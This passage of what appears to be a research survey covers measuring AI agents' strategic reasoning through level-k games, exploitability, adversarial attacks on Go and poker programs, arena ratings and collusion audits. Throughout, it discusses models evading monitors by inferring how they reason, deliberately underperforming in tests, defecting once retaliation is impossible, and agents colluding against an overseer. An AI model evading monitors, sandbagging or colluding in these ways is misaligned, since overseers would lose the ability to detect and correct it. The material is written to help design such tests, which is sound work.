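| 2 | (90 − 24)/2 = 33 | (78 − 30)/2 = 24 | 3/12 = 1/4 |
| 3 | (90 − 24)/2 = 33 | (78 − 33)/2 = 22.5 | 3/12 = 1/4 |
| 4 | (90 − 22.5)/2 = 33.75 | (78 − 33)/2 = 22.5 | 3.75/12 = 5/16 |
| Equilibrium | 34 | 22 | 4/12 = 1/3 |

A level-1 firm expects its rival to keep producing 30 units, so it does not react to the rise in costs. A level-2 firm expects the rival to cut back to 24, so it raises its own output to make up part of the difference. The equilibrium row comes from solving the two best-response formulas together.

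Each sensitivity can be calculated from the sensitivity two levels down, S. For each extra dollar of cost, the rival cuts its output by 1/2 because of the cost itself and by another S/2 because it expects firm 1 to expand. Firm 1 then raises its output by half of that total cut, which is 1/4 + S/4. Starting from 0, this gives 1/4, 5/16 and 21/64, and the values approach 1/3.

Levels 2 and 3 have the same sensitivity, but a second experiment can separate them. If firm 1's cost rises to $42 and firm 2's stays at $30, firm 1 is in the position that firm 2 had in the first experiment. It produces 24 units at levels 1 and 2, and 22.5 at levels 3 and 4. A firm that chose 33 in the first experiment is therefore at level 2 if it chooses 24 in the second, and at level 3 if it chooses 22.5.

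A higher sensitivity does not always mean deeper reasoning. Suppose two copies of a model run the two firms and maximise their combined profit. At equal costs they might produce 22.5 units each. Once firm 2's costs rise, combined profit is highest if firm 1 makes all 45, so its sensitivity is 22.5/12, or about 1.9. No level of best-responding gives a value above 1/3 in this game, so a tester who sees 1.9 should look for cooperation.

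### Noise, step size and memorised formulas

Small differences in sensitivity take many runs to measure. Suppose a model's output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 units. A tester then needs about 16 runs at each cost to have an 80% chance of telling level 1 from level 2 at the 5% significance level. Telling level 2 from equilibrium takes about 140, and telling level 4 from equilibrium takes more than 2,000.

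The incentives in this example are also weak. If firm 2 produces 22 units, firm 1 earns $1,156 by producing 34 and $1,140 by staying at 30, so ignoring its rival costs it only 1.4% of its profit. If an agent makes more mistakes when less profit is at stake, its choices here will be noisy, however well it reasons.

A larger step (the amount by which the tester changes the rival's cost) helps with both problems. If firm 2's cost rises by $45, to $75, firm 1 produces 41.25 units at level 2 and 45 in equilibrium. The gap is now 3.75 units instead of 1, and about ten runs at each cost are enough. But if the step is too large, and firm 2's cost reaches $90, even a level-1 rival stops producing, so firm 1 makes 45 units at level 2 and every higher level. Its measured sensitivity is then 15/60, or 1/4, and a deep reasoner looks like a level-2 firm. If the step is too small, the change in output can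 be lost to rounding. A $1 rise moves the equilibrium output by a third of a unit, which disappears if the model answers in whole numbers. Testers should therefore use several step sizes and fix them in advance.

A model might also reproduce the right response from memory. Economics textbooks give the equilibrium output in this game as (120 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3, where c₁ and c₂ are the firms' unit costs. A model that recalls the formula will show a sensitivity of exactly 1/3 without predicting anything. To catch this, the tester can add a fact that the formula leaves out, such as a contract that commits firm 2 to deliver exactly 30 units whatever its costs. Firm 1's best response is then 30 at either cost, while the formula still gives 34. A model that has reasoned about its rival will change its output in response to firm 2's cost only when firm 2 is free to adjust its own output.

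Memorisation seems to be a problem in this area. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites one study in which language models did far worse on randomly generated payoff tables than on well-known games. In another study it cites, the models kept playing the familiar strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs and moved the equilibrium.

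Zhang and Sarkar's solution is a game that a simple learned rule cannot solve. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for an amount from 1 to 20 and receives it. A player earns a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the right-hand one. A level-0 player asks for 20, and players at levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 respectively. A model that has only learned to subtract 3 will go wrong at level 4.

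The ring game also meets a condition that Zhang and Sarkar call level-K distinguishability, which requires every level up to some maximum K to lead to a different action. The Cournot game with equal costs fails this condition because players at every level produce 30.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Much of the evidence on depth of reasoning comes from another game, the beauty contest. Its name goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would choose; *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes the passage. In the modern version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

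Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first-round guesses clustered near 37 in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, published in 1995. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who guessed 0 would have been much further from the target than a level-2 player.

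The level-k model assumes that every player expects all the others to be one level below them. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at step k expects a mixture of all the lower steps. The mixture follows a Poisson distribution, with the share at step j proportional to τʲ/j!, where τ is the average number of steps in the population. If τ is 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the step-2 player guesses 26.7. A step-3 player guesses about 23.9, well above the 14.8 of a level-3 player. The same guess can therefore imply different depths under the two models.

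*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models by adding one parameter, p. A player at level k weights each lower level h in proportion to its real share times p^(k−h). When p is 1, the player has the same beliefs as in the cognitive hierarchy model, and as p approaches 0, all the weight falls on the level just below.

To estimate depth from data, researchers assume that each guess equals some level's predicted guess plus random noise. They then find the mixture of levels, or the value of τ, that makes the observed guesses most probable. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) applies this method to 100 independent guesses from each of six language models and to earlier human data. People typically reason at levels 0, 1 or 2, and few play the equilibrium. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the three models trained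 for reasoning scored one to two levels higher on average than the three standard models and often higher than people, with OpenAI's o1 scoring highest.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 play the game, and both guessed 50, the level-0 answer. By contrast, Teo cites a 2025 comparison in which newer models guessed around 18, roughly halfway between levels 2 and 3.

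The two-player version of the game is a poor test of depth because the lower number always wins, so a model can work out that 0 is safe without predicting its opponent. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) used this version, though it sensibly disguised the game's description so that models could not simply recall published analyses.

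Teo doubts that models work out their level of reasoning from the particular game they are playing. He tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the beauty contest and on a repeated game in which four players chose how much to contribute to a common pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that they retrieve a level according to the type of game. However, the models were small, and Teo cites another study, covering 25 models, in which cooperation did collapse in the final round.

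### Playing against human records

A deep reasoner is not necessarily good at predicting people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) had 20 language models play the beauty contest against recorded moves from a large collection of human games. The models saw the averages of earlier rounds and tried to win the next one. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of the time. Comparing the models with each other is more informative than this figure, which is hard to judge on its own because each of six equally good players would win about 17% of the time, and each of twenty only 5%.

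OpenAI's newer reasoning models did worse than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-5.4 won 8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.6 Terra 11%. In a separate task, Huang and colleagues asked each model for a first-round guess many times and measured how far, on average, its guesses would have to move to match the human distribution. The distance was 35.5 points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 19.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The measure does not show the direction of the error, but a model that always guessed 0 while people averaged in the mid-30s would be about 35.5 points away. If they did guess this way, it would suggest that they lost because they reasoned all the way to the equilibrium while the people they played against did not.

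Human-like guesses are not enough to win either. Llama 3.3 70B, at 15.3 points, was closer to the human distribution than Claude Sonnet 4.6 was, yet it won only 6% of the time.

### Low ability or low expectations

The main objection to using levels as a measure of ability is that a low score may reflect low expectations of the opponents, as in the paired-games test. Someone who could carry out ten steps of reasoning will still guess 33 if they expect everyone else to choose at random. In a group that averages 37, a perfect forecaster would guess about 25 and be scored near level 2.

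Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016) devised a way to separate the two explanations in people in *Who is Strategic?*. Stanford undergraduates each played 20 two-person guessing games without learning the results. In one game, player A can guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half of B's guess, while B can guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times A's guess. Players earn more the closer they are to their targets. A level-0 B averages 300, so a level-1 A guesses 150. A level-1 B would guess 750 but is limited to 500, so a level-2 A guesses 250. A level-3 A guesses 112.5, and A's equilibrium guess is 100.

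The researchers assigned a person to a type if at least 8 of their 20 guesses were within half a unit of that type's prediction. This classified 45 of the 150 people in the three main versions of the experiment: 14 as level 1, 10 as level 2, 2 as level 3, 15 as equilibrium players, and 4 as following a related rule that first discards dominated guesses.

In a surprise second phase, 76 of the subjects played the same games again from the other side. Their opponent was now a computer that repeated their own earlier guesses, which they could not see. To do well, they had to work out what they had guessed before and best-respond to it, so their expectations of other people no longer mattered.

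Only 31 of the 76 players gave the best response in at least 8 of the 20 games. They included 81% of the people classified in the first phase and 20% of the rest. Eleven of the 15 people at levels 1 to 3 reached this threshold, so most of them could reason one step further than their level suggested. However, the level-1 group was small, and only 5 of its 9 members reached the threshold.

Two controls support this reading. When other subjects could see the guesses they were responding to, almost all of their 600 answers were best responses, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. Memory is an unlikely explanation for success, because none of the 20 people who tried to recall arbitrary guesses got as many as 8 right.

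The experiment also provides error rates for the classification, which are rarely available in this field. If we treat the second-phase results as correct, classifying people by their first-phase guesses missed 10 of the 31 who could best-respond (32%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 45 who could not (11%). A developer that inferred strategic ability from a level estimate might make similar mistakes, though error rates for Stanford students may not apply to language models.

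People's expectations of their opponents do not explain every case of low-level play. Fragiadakis and colleagues discuss an earlier auction experiment by Niederle and two other economists, in which people bid against their own past bidding rule. Even though they could see the rule, they failed to best-respond to it, so ability may be the limit in harder games. In another study, researchers told people how their opponents had scored on cognitive tests, and only some adjusted their play in the expected direction. One possible reason is that a clever opponent may still expect little of others and so play at a low level.

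Kader and Lee's preliminary checks suggest that expectations about other players affect language models' estimated levels too. When told what the other players had chosen, all six models gave suitable best responses, including the standard models that later scored low. The models also moved to higher levels over repeated rounds in which they learned the results. A single estimate therefore doesn't measure a fixed property of a model.

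Testers could easily run the second phase of *Who is Strategic?* on a language model. In a new conversation without stored memory, the model cannot look up its earlier guesses, so it has to work them out again.

### Telling the model who it is playing

A simpler remedy, as with the paired games, is to state the opponent's type in the prompt. In the Cournot game, the tester could say that firm 2 is a program that calculates its most profitable output on the assumption that firm 1 will produce 30 units. At a cost of $42, the program will make 24 units, so the right answer for firm 1 is 33. If the program is at level 3, the right answer is 33.75.

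Zhang and Sarkar applied this method to four models in the ring game and three two-player games. In one of the two-player games, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent. Level-0 players ask for 70, level-1 players for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The prompt described an opponent at some level from 0 to 9, and the model had to play one level higher.

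Three of the models (Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) gave the exact answer in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, but its answers were within one level of the target in at least 91% of trials in every game, because beyond level 4 it consistently stopped one step short. Its written reasoning showed that it calculated each best response correctly but did not carry out enough of them. Exact scoring would put Sonnet far behind the other models, while allowing an error of one level would put it among the best. The lenient score is more sensible for a capability threshold, since a model that can take eight correct steps can presumably take a ninth.

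Telling the model its opponent's type also spares it from having to infer that type. A model trying to evade a monitor will rarely have a description of how the monitor reasons, and will have to infer this from the monitor's behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar tested such inference by giving the models 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of a description. Even when the noise in those moves was low enough to reveal the opponent's level, accuracy fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction game and to below 3% in a bargaining game, though it stayed above 80% in the game with requests from 50 to 70.

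Some of these failures had little to do with depth of reasoning. Against level-0 opponents, the models often identified the opponent's action correctly and then reasoned several steps too far. Against level-9 opponents, they again identified the opponent almost perfectly. But in the game where they should have asked for 50, the lowest amount allowed, they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

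## Measuring how well an agent plays against others

Skill has to be measured separately from whether an agent takes its rivals' incentives into account, because an agent can do so and still play badly, or ignore those incentives and play very well, as a maxmin poker player does. The main measures of skill are the best-response gap, distance from equilibrium, exploitability and tournament ratings. These can rank the same agents in opposite orders, so a developer that wanted to base a threshold on skill would have to decide which of them tracks danger.

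### Four measures of skill

Let U(π, σ) be the average payoff of an agent that follows strategy π against an opponent that follows strategy σ. The best-response gap is the payoff the agent gives up by not playing the best reply to that opponent:

gap(π, σ) = max U(π′, σ) − U(π, σ), with the maximum over all strategies π′ open to the agent.

Exploitability assumes the worst possible opponent instead of the actual one. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is

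exploitability(π) = v − min U(π, σ′), with the minimum over all strategies σ′ open to the opponent.

Here v is the agent's average payoff when both players follow equilibrium strategies.

In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors where the loser pays the winner $1, both players choose each move a third of the time, and v is 0. The table shows how three agents do when their actual opponent always plays rock. Distance from equilibrium is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's probabilities and the equilibrium ones.

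| Agent | Payoff against always-rock | Best-response gap | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The agent that always plays paper does best against this opponent but worst against one that knows it always plays paper. The equilibrium player breaks even on average against any opponent, even one that makes mistakes.

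With continuous actions, an agent's distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of how much it can lose by deviating. An agent can be very close to equilibrium and still be highly exploitable, as Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) observed in one of the test games in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*. Suppose two players each pick a number between −1,000 and 1,000, and the second pays the first the product in dollars. In equilibrium both pick 0. If the first player picks 0.01, the second can pick −1,000 and win $10. In the Cournot game, by contrast, a firm that produced 30 units instead of 34 gave up only 1.4% of its profit.

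Tournament ratings use only the results of games. In the Bradley–Terry model, each agent has a strength γ, and agent A beats agent B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). The Elo scale used in chess expresses strength in points as 400 × log₁₀ γ, so an agent with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time.

A single number per agent cannot represent a cycle. If always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors play each other, all three get the same rating, which implies even odds in matches whose results are certain. If a second always-rock player joins, always-paper rises to the top without changing its play. The ranking also depends on the method used. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents for a card game, also ranks agents by how many opponents they beat in more than half of their games. An agent that narrowly beats every opponent comes first by that count, but the Bradley–Terry method may rank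 it below an agent that wins by larger margins.

### Why testers can usually find only a lower bound

To compute exploitability exactly, a tester must find the opponent's best reply in every situation that could arise. This is feasible in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with 288 situations that the players can tell apart, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) reports exact values for it. But two-player no-limit Texas hold'em can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, largely because players may bet any number of chips. In games with continuous actions, a tester cannot list all the possible actions.

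Testers can allow only a few bet sizes, but then they measure exploitability in a simpler game, which can greatly understate it. Lisý and Bowling (2016) show this in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. When the opponent could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything, the best reply to one bot won 0.09 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) With 56 bet sizes available, a fairly crude attacker won about 2.4 big blinds per hand.

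The usual alternative is to fix the agent's strategy and look for an opponent that beats it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that fixing the agent's strategy turns the game into a single-agent problem for the opponent, so any method for solving such problems can be used. Some researchers search a few moves ahead, and others train a neural network as the opponent. The opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more on average than the best one.

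The bound can be loose even for a trivial agent. Lisý and Bowling tested a bot that always calls, in a game where each player has 200 big blinds. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if ahead, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Their attacker won 34 when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the third round.

A falling bound is also ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an attacker against successive versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attacker's winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. The agent may have lost its weaknesses, or the attacker may have failed to find the ones that remained.

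### Go programs with a blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary.

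The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting where KataGo plays far above the best human level. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

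Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs because it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary eventually lost all 50 games against one of the retrained networks. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network running with a stronger search setting.

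Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 search steps per move. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power still won 81% of games at 512 steps. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but the weakness remained.

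### Poker bots more exploitable than folding

Lisý and Bowling's attacker, called local best response, needs access to the bot's strategy. After each of the bot's actions, it updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the bot might hold. It picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody will bet again. Because it looks only one action ahead, it needs little compute but is far from optimal.

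They used it on four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. A player that folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because it alternates between paying the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large. With 97.5% confidence, each of the four bots could lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand, at least four times as much as the player that always folds.

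The competition had shown no sign of this, since less than 24 thousandths per hand separated the top three in their matches. Slumbot, which came second, beat Act1 head to head, but local best response won more from Slumbot (about 4,000) than from Act1 (about 3,300). These figures do not prove that Act1 was less exploitable, because both are lower bounds and local best response may have missed weaknesses in Act1.

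Later programs resisted this attack. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost more than 350 thousandths per hand to its program, but that a longer lookahead might still find weaknesses. Kubíček and colleagues have since used a single graphics processor to train a strategy that treats bets as continuous. It plays on a par with the latest Slumbot head to head, but that result doesn't show how exploitable either program is.

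### Why low exploitability is a poor danger criterion

Suppose a developer treated an agent as dangerous once its exploitability fell below one big blind. The player that always folds would trigger this threshold, but the four competition bots would not. KataGo would also look safe on a similar test in Go, although it can beat any human who does not know how to exploit it. Exploitability measures how an agent does against an opponent that knows its strategy perfectly, and most people who face a dangerous system will not know its strategy that well.

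An exploitable system gives its overseers a way to win only if they find the weakness in time. KataGo had been public since 2019 and players used it heavily, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had described these weaknesses before them. Their search also relied on a frozen target that they could query as often as they liked.

The best-response gap is more relevant to oversight, because the danger depends on how well a model does against the monitor it faces. The Go adversary would get a very low rating in an ordinary tournament, yet it beat a superhuman opponent almost every time. A model might likewise be mediocre at games in general but very good at getting past one monitor.

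*AlphaExploitem* (2026) compares results across opponents by dividing an agent's winnings by the most that any strategy could win from the same opponent. This share is meaningless when there is almost nothing to win, so the study leaves out an equilibrium opponent from which even the best strategy would win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand. In larger games, testers would have to estimate the maximum by training an agent to exploit the opponent. If a model wins 30 points and the best known strategy wins 40, the model's share appears to be 75%, but if a better strategy could win 60, the true share is 50%. An incomplete search therefore overstates the model's skill, so the error would lead testers to flag a model that hasn't reached a safety threshold, not to miss one that has.

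### Language models in public game arenas

The largest public source of ratings is Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched in 2025. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 games and matches between 39 models. The ten games are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, a version of Hex with hidden moves, bargaining, a word-association game and a coin-collecting game. All ten carry equal weight in the overall rating, so half of the rating comes from board games in which neither player has hidden information.

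In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). GPT-6 Luna came last with 78. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Gemini 4 Argon 59% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 88% of the time.

Two models can have nearly equal overall ratings but different skills. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart. Opus 5 won their matchups in every board game of pure calculation except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Sol's strengths are probably closer to what the safety policies describe, since poker and bargaining involve hidden information.

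The ratings also depend on the pool of models. GPT-5.5 led the first release with 311 points but had 284 in the later one, after 16 models had joined and the researchers had rerun eight others or their predecessors' entries with updated software. It would therefore have met a threshold of 300 points in the first release but not in the later one. Testing against a fixed panel of programs would avoid this problem and need not be prohibitively expensive, since adding the 16 new models cost about $640,000 in computing fees, or $40,000 each.

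Game Arena has also hosted Werewolf, a game closer to subterfuge. Hidden "werewolves" try to mislead the other players, who try to identify them through discussion. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, presents it as a safe way to test how well models deceive and how well they detect manipulation. But Werewolf is not among the ten games in the November rating.

### Similar competitive play, different cooperation

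How models treat other players involves more than whether they win. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in total. The April study covered auctions, bargaining, guessing games and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Sixteen models played each other. The other nine, which were more advanced, played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

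Affonso concludes that the models converge on competitive play, as an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. The case for convergence is weaker for strategic depth, where scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. It also changed sharply between generations, falling from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models.

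The last round is the most informative for oversight. All players knew that most games would end after ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Overseers worry about models that behave well only while others can retaliate, and an average cooperation rate would not reveal this pattern. However, defecting in the last round is also the correct way to maximise points, so it does not show that Gemini 3 Pro would do the same at work. The more advanced models also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their individual figures are imprecise.

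### Opponents, people and languages

A skill score can depend heavily on the choice of opponent, as comparisons with people show. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots, and compared the results with earlier human data. One bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats its last one. On average, the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of this bot, and people finished 2.0 ahead. The other bot repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move that its last one beats. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, but the models finished 6.4 behind.

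An agent that had worked out either bot's rule should have beaten it. The models seem to have had fixed habits that happened to work against one of the bots. Only Claude 3.7 beat both, though newer models may do much better. A tester who had used only the first bot would have rated the models above people.

Scores can also shift when the strategic problem stays the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in English and in Vietnamese. They also multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or by 10, which doesn't change either player's best responses. Cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. A developer that tested only in English could therefore misjudge whether a model crosses a threshold.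 Running each game in several languages and at several payoff scales would at least show how large this error is.

### Do game skills carry over to open-ended settings?

Nobody has shown that performance in games carries over to strategic behaviour outside them. Affonso planned to test the models with different cover stories and goals but did not do so at scale, and notes that transfer to natural-language interactions with real stakes is untested. A game supplies the rules, the legal moves and the score, whereas a model trying to evade oversight would have to work out for itself who is watching, what they can see and what counts as being caught.

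Researchers could test the link by giving the same models a set of games and a set of tasks with a hidden objective and a monitor, and checking whether the scores correlate. With 39 models, a correlation above about 0.32 would be statistically significant at the 5% level, if the models were independent. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even a strong correlation might reflect general ability. To show a more specific link, the game scores would have to predict success against monitors among models that do equally well on ordinary benchmarks.

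Even then, deliberate underperformance would remain a problem, because in most games it is easy to tell which moves are bad.

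## Testing for collusion and other group behaviour

Developers usually test one model at a time, but people often run models in groups, such as several copies on one project or rival sellers in one market. A test on a single agent can understate what a group can do. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, cites a 2024 study in which teams of language-model agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. A group can also cause harm even though each member looks harmless when tested alone. A threshold that applies to a single model would miss such cases. If the threshold applies to the group instead, the developer has to decide which group to test.

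Economists have a similar problem with collusion. Two shops that charge high prices may have agreed to do so, or each may fear starting a price war or just be bad at setting prices. American courts generally look for an explicit agreement, and algorithms that never communicate don't make one. Researchers have therefore developed two tests that need no evidence of an agreement. The first is whether sellers that cut their prices are punished, and the second is whether a seller passed up profits it could have made.

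### Forcing a price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. High prices alone don't count, because sellers may charge them by mistake.

Their sellers were two Q-learning programs. Such a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation, and updates it by trial and error. Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, was about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about $1.92. The programs' only input was the previous round's prices, and they had no instruction to collude. They took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and by then their profits were 70% to 90% of the way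 from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the figure fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let both set prices as before. In a common case, both had settled at $1.78. After the cut, the other program lowered its price to about $1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds.

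A seller that cuts its price to $1.61, the most profitable price when its rival charges $1.78, earns about 10% more in that round. But if it charges $1.56 in the next round and its rival charges $1.54, it earns about 23% less than it did before the cut. Punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

A seller may lower its price after a rival's cut to punish the rival, or simply because its own most profitable price usually falls when the rival becomes cheaper. Against a rival at $1.61, the most profitable price would be $1.53, almost exactly what the programs chose. Small cuts distinguish the two explanations better. Against a rival at $1.74, the most profitable price would be $1.59, but the programs went down to about $1.54 however small the cut was. They also priced almost competitively when the researchers removed their memory of past prices, which they would need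 to punish a rival.

Testers could run the same experiment on language models by saving a simulation, continuing it several times with and without the forced price cut, and comparing the rival's prices. To look for collusion against an overseer, a tester could similarly make one agent report another's mistake, then check whether the other agents withhold help from the agent that reported it.

### Auditing prices and sales

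The second test uses only records of what a seller did. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), a seller is not colluding if it comes close to best-responding to the market, including the other sellers' prices. The measure is calibrated regret, the average extra profit per round that the seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one:

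calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit the seller would have made in that round at price p, and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price. As a seller learns to compete, its calibrated regret should shrink towards zero.

Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two sellers whose unit costs are 10 and 20 cents. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between $0 and $1, and buys the one that offers more value above its price, or nothing if neither is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 50 and 55 cents. Suppose the sellers instead charge 60 and 65 cents. The table shows what the first seller would earn from 1,000 buyers at several prices while its rival stays at 65 cents.

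| First seller's price | Units sold | Profit if a unit costs 10 cents | Profit if a unit costs 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 439 | $175.50 | $109.70 |
| $0.55 | 389 | $174.90 | $116.60 |
| $0.60 | 339 | $169.40 | $118.60 |
| $0.65 | 289 | $158.80 | $115.50 |

At its true cost of 10 cents, the seller gives up about $6 per 1,000 buyers by charging 60 cents instead of 50, a regret of about $0.006 per buyer. If its cost were 25 cents, 60 cents would be the best price in the table and its regret would be zero. An auditor may know only a range of possible costs. The test then uses the cost in that range that makes the seller's regret lowest, to give the seller the benefit of the doubt. A colluding seller can therefore pass if the range is too wide.

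A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. It can miss collusion by a seller with private information. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and charges everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival. It earns an average of 17.8 cents per buyer, slightly more than the 17.7 cents it would earn from the best single price, so it has no external regret. But if it charged 60 cents whenever it now charges 66, its profit from those sales would rise from 15.8 to 17.1 cents per buyer. Calibrated regret detects this because it is calculated separately for each price.

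For every round, the auditor needs the price, the number of units sold, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each possible price. To estimate sales at prices that the seller did not choose in a given round, the auditor gives more weight to rarely used prices. For instance, if the seller charges 55 cents in 5% of rounds, each sale at that price counts 20 times.

In the original audit, sellers had to use every possible price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement because an honest seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. Their audit makes the assumption least favourable to the seller that still fits the data. For a price the seller never used, it assumes sales as high as at the next lower price the seller did use. If the seller used no lower price, it assumes that everyone would have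 bought. A seller that charges 60 cents in every round therefore fails, because the auditor must assume that every buyer would have bought at 55 cents.

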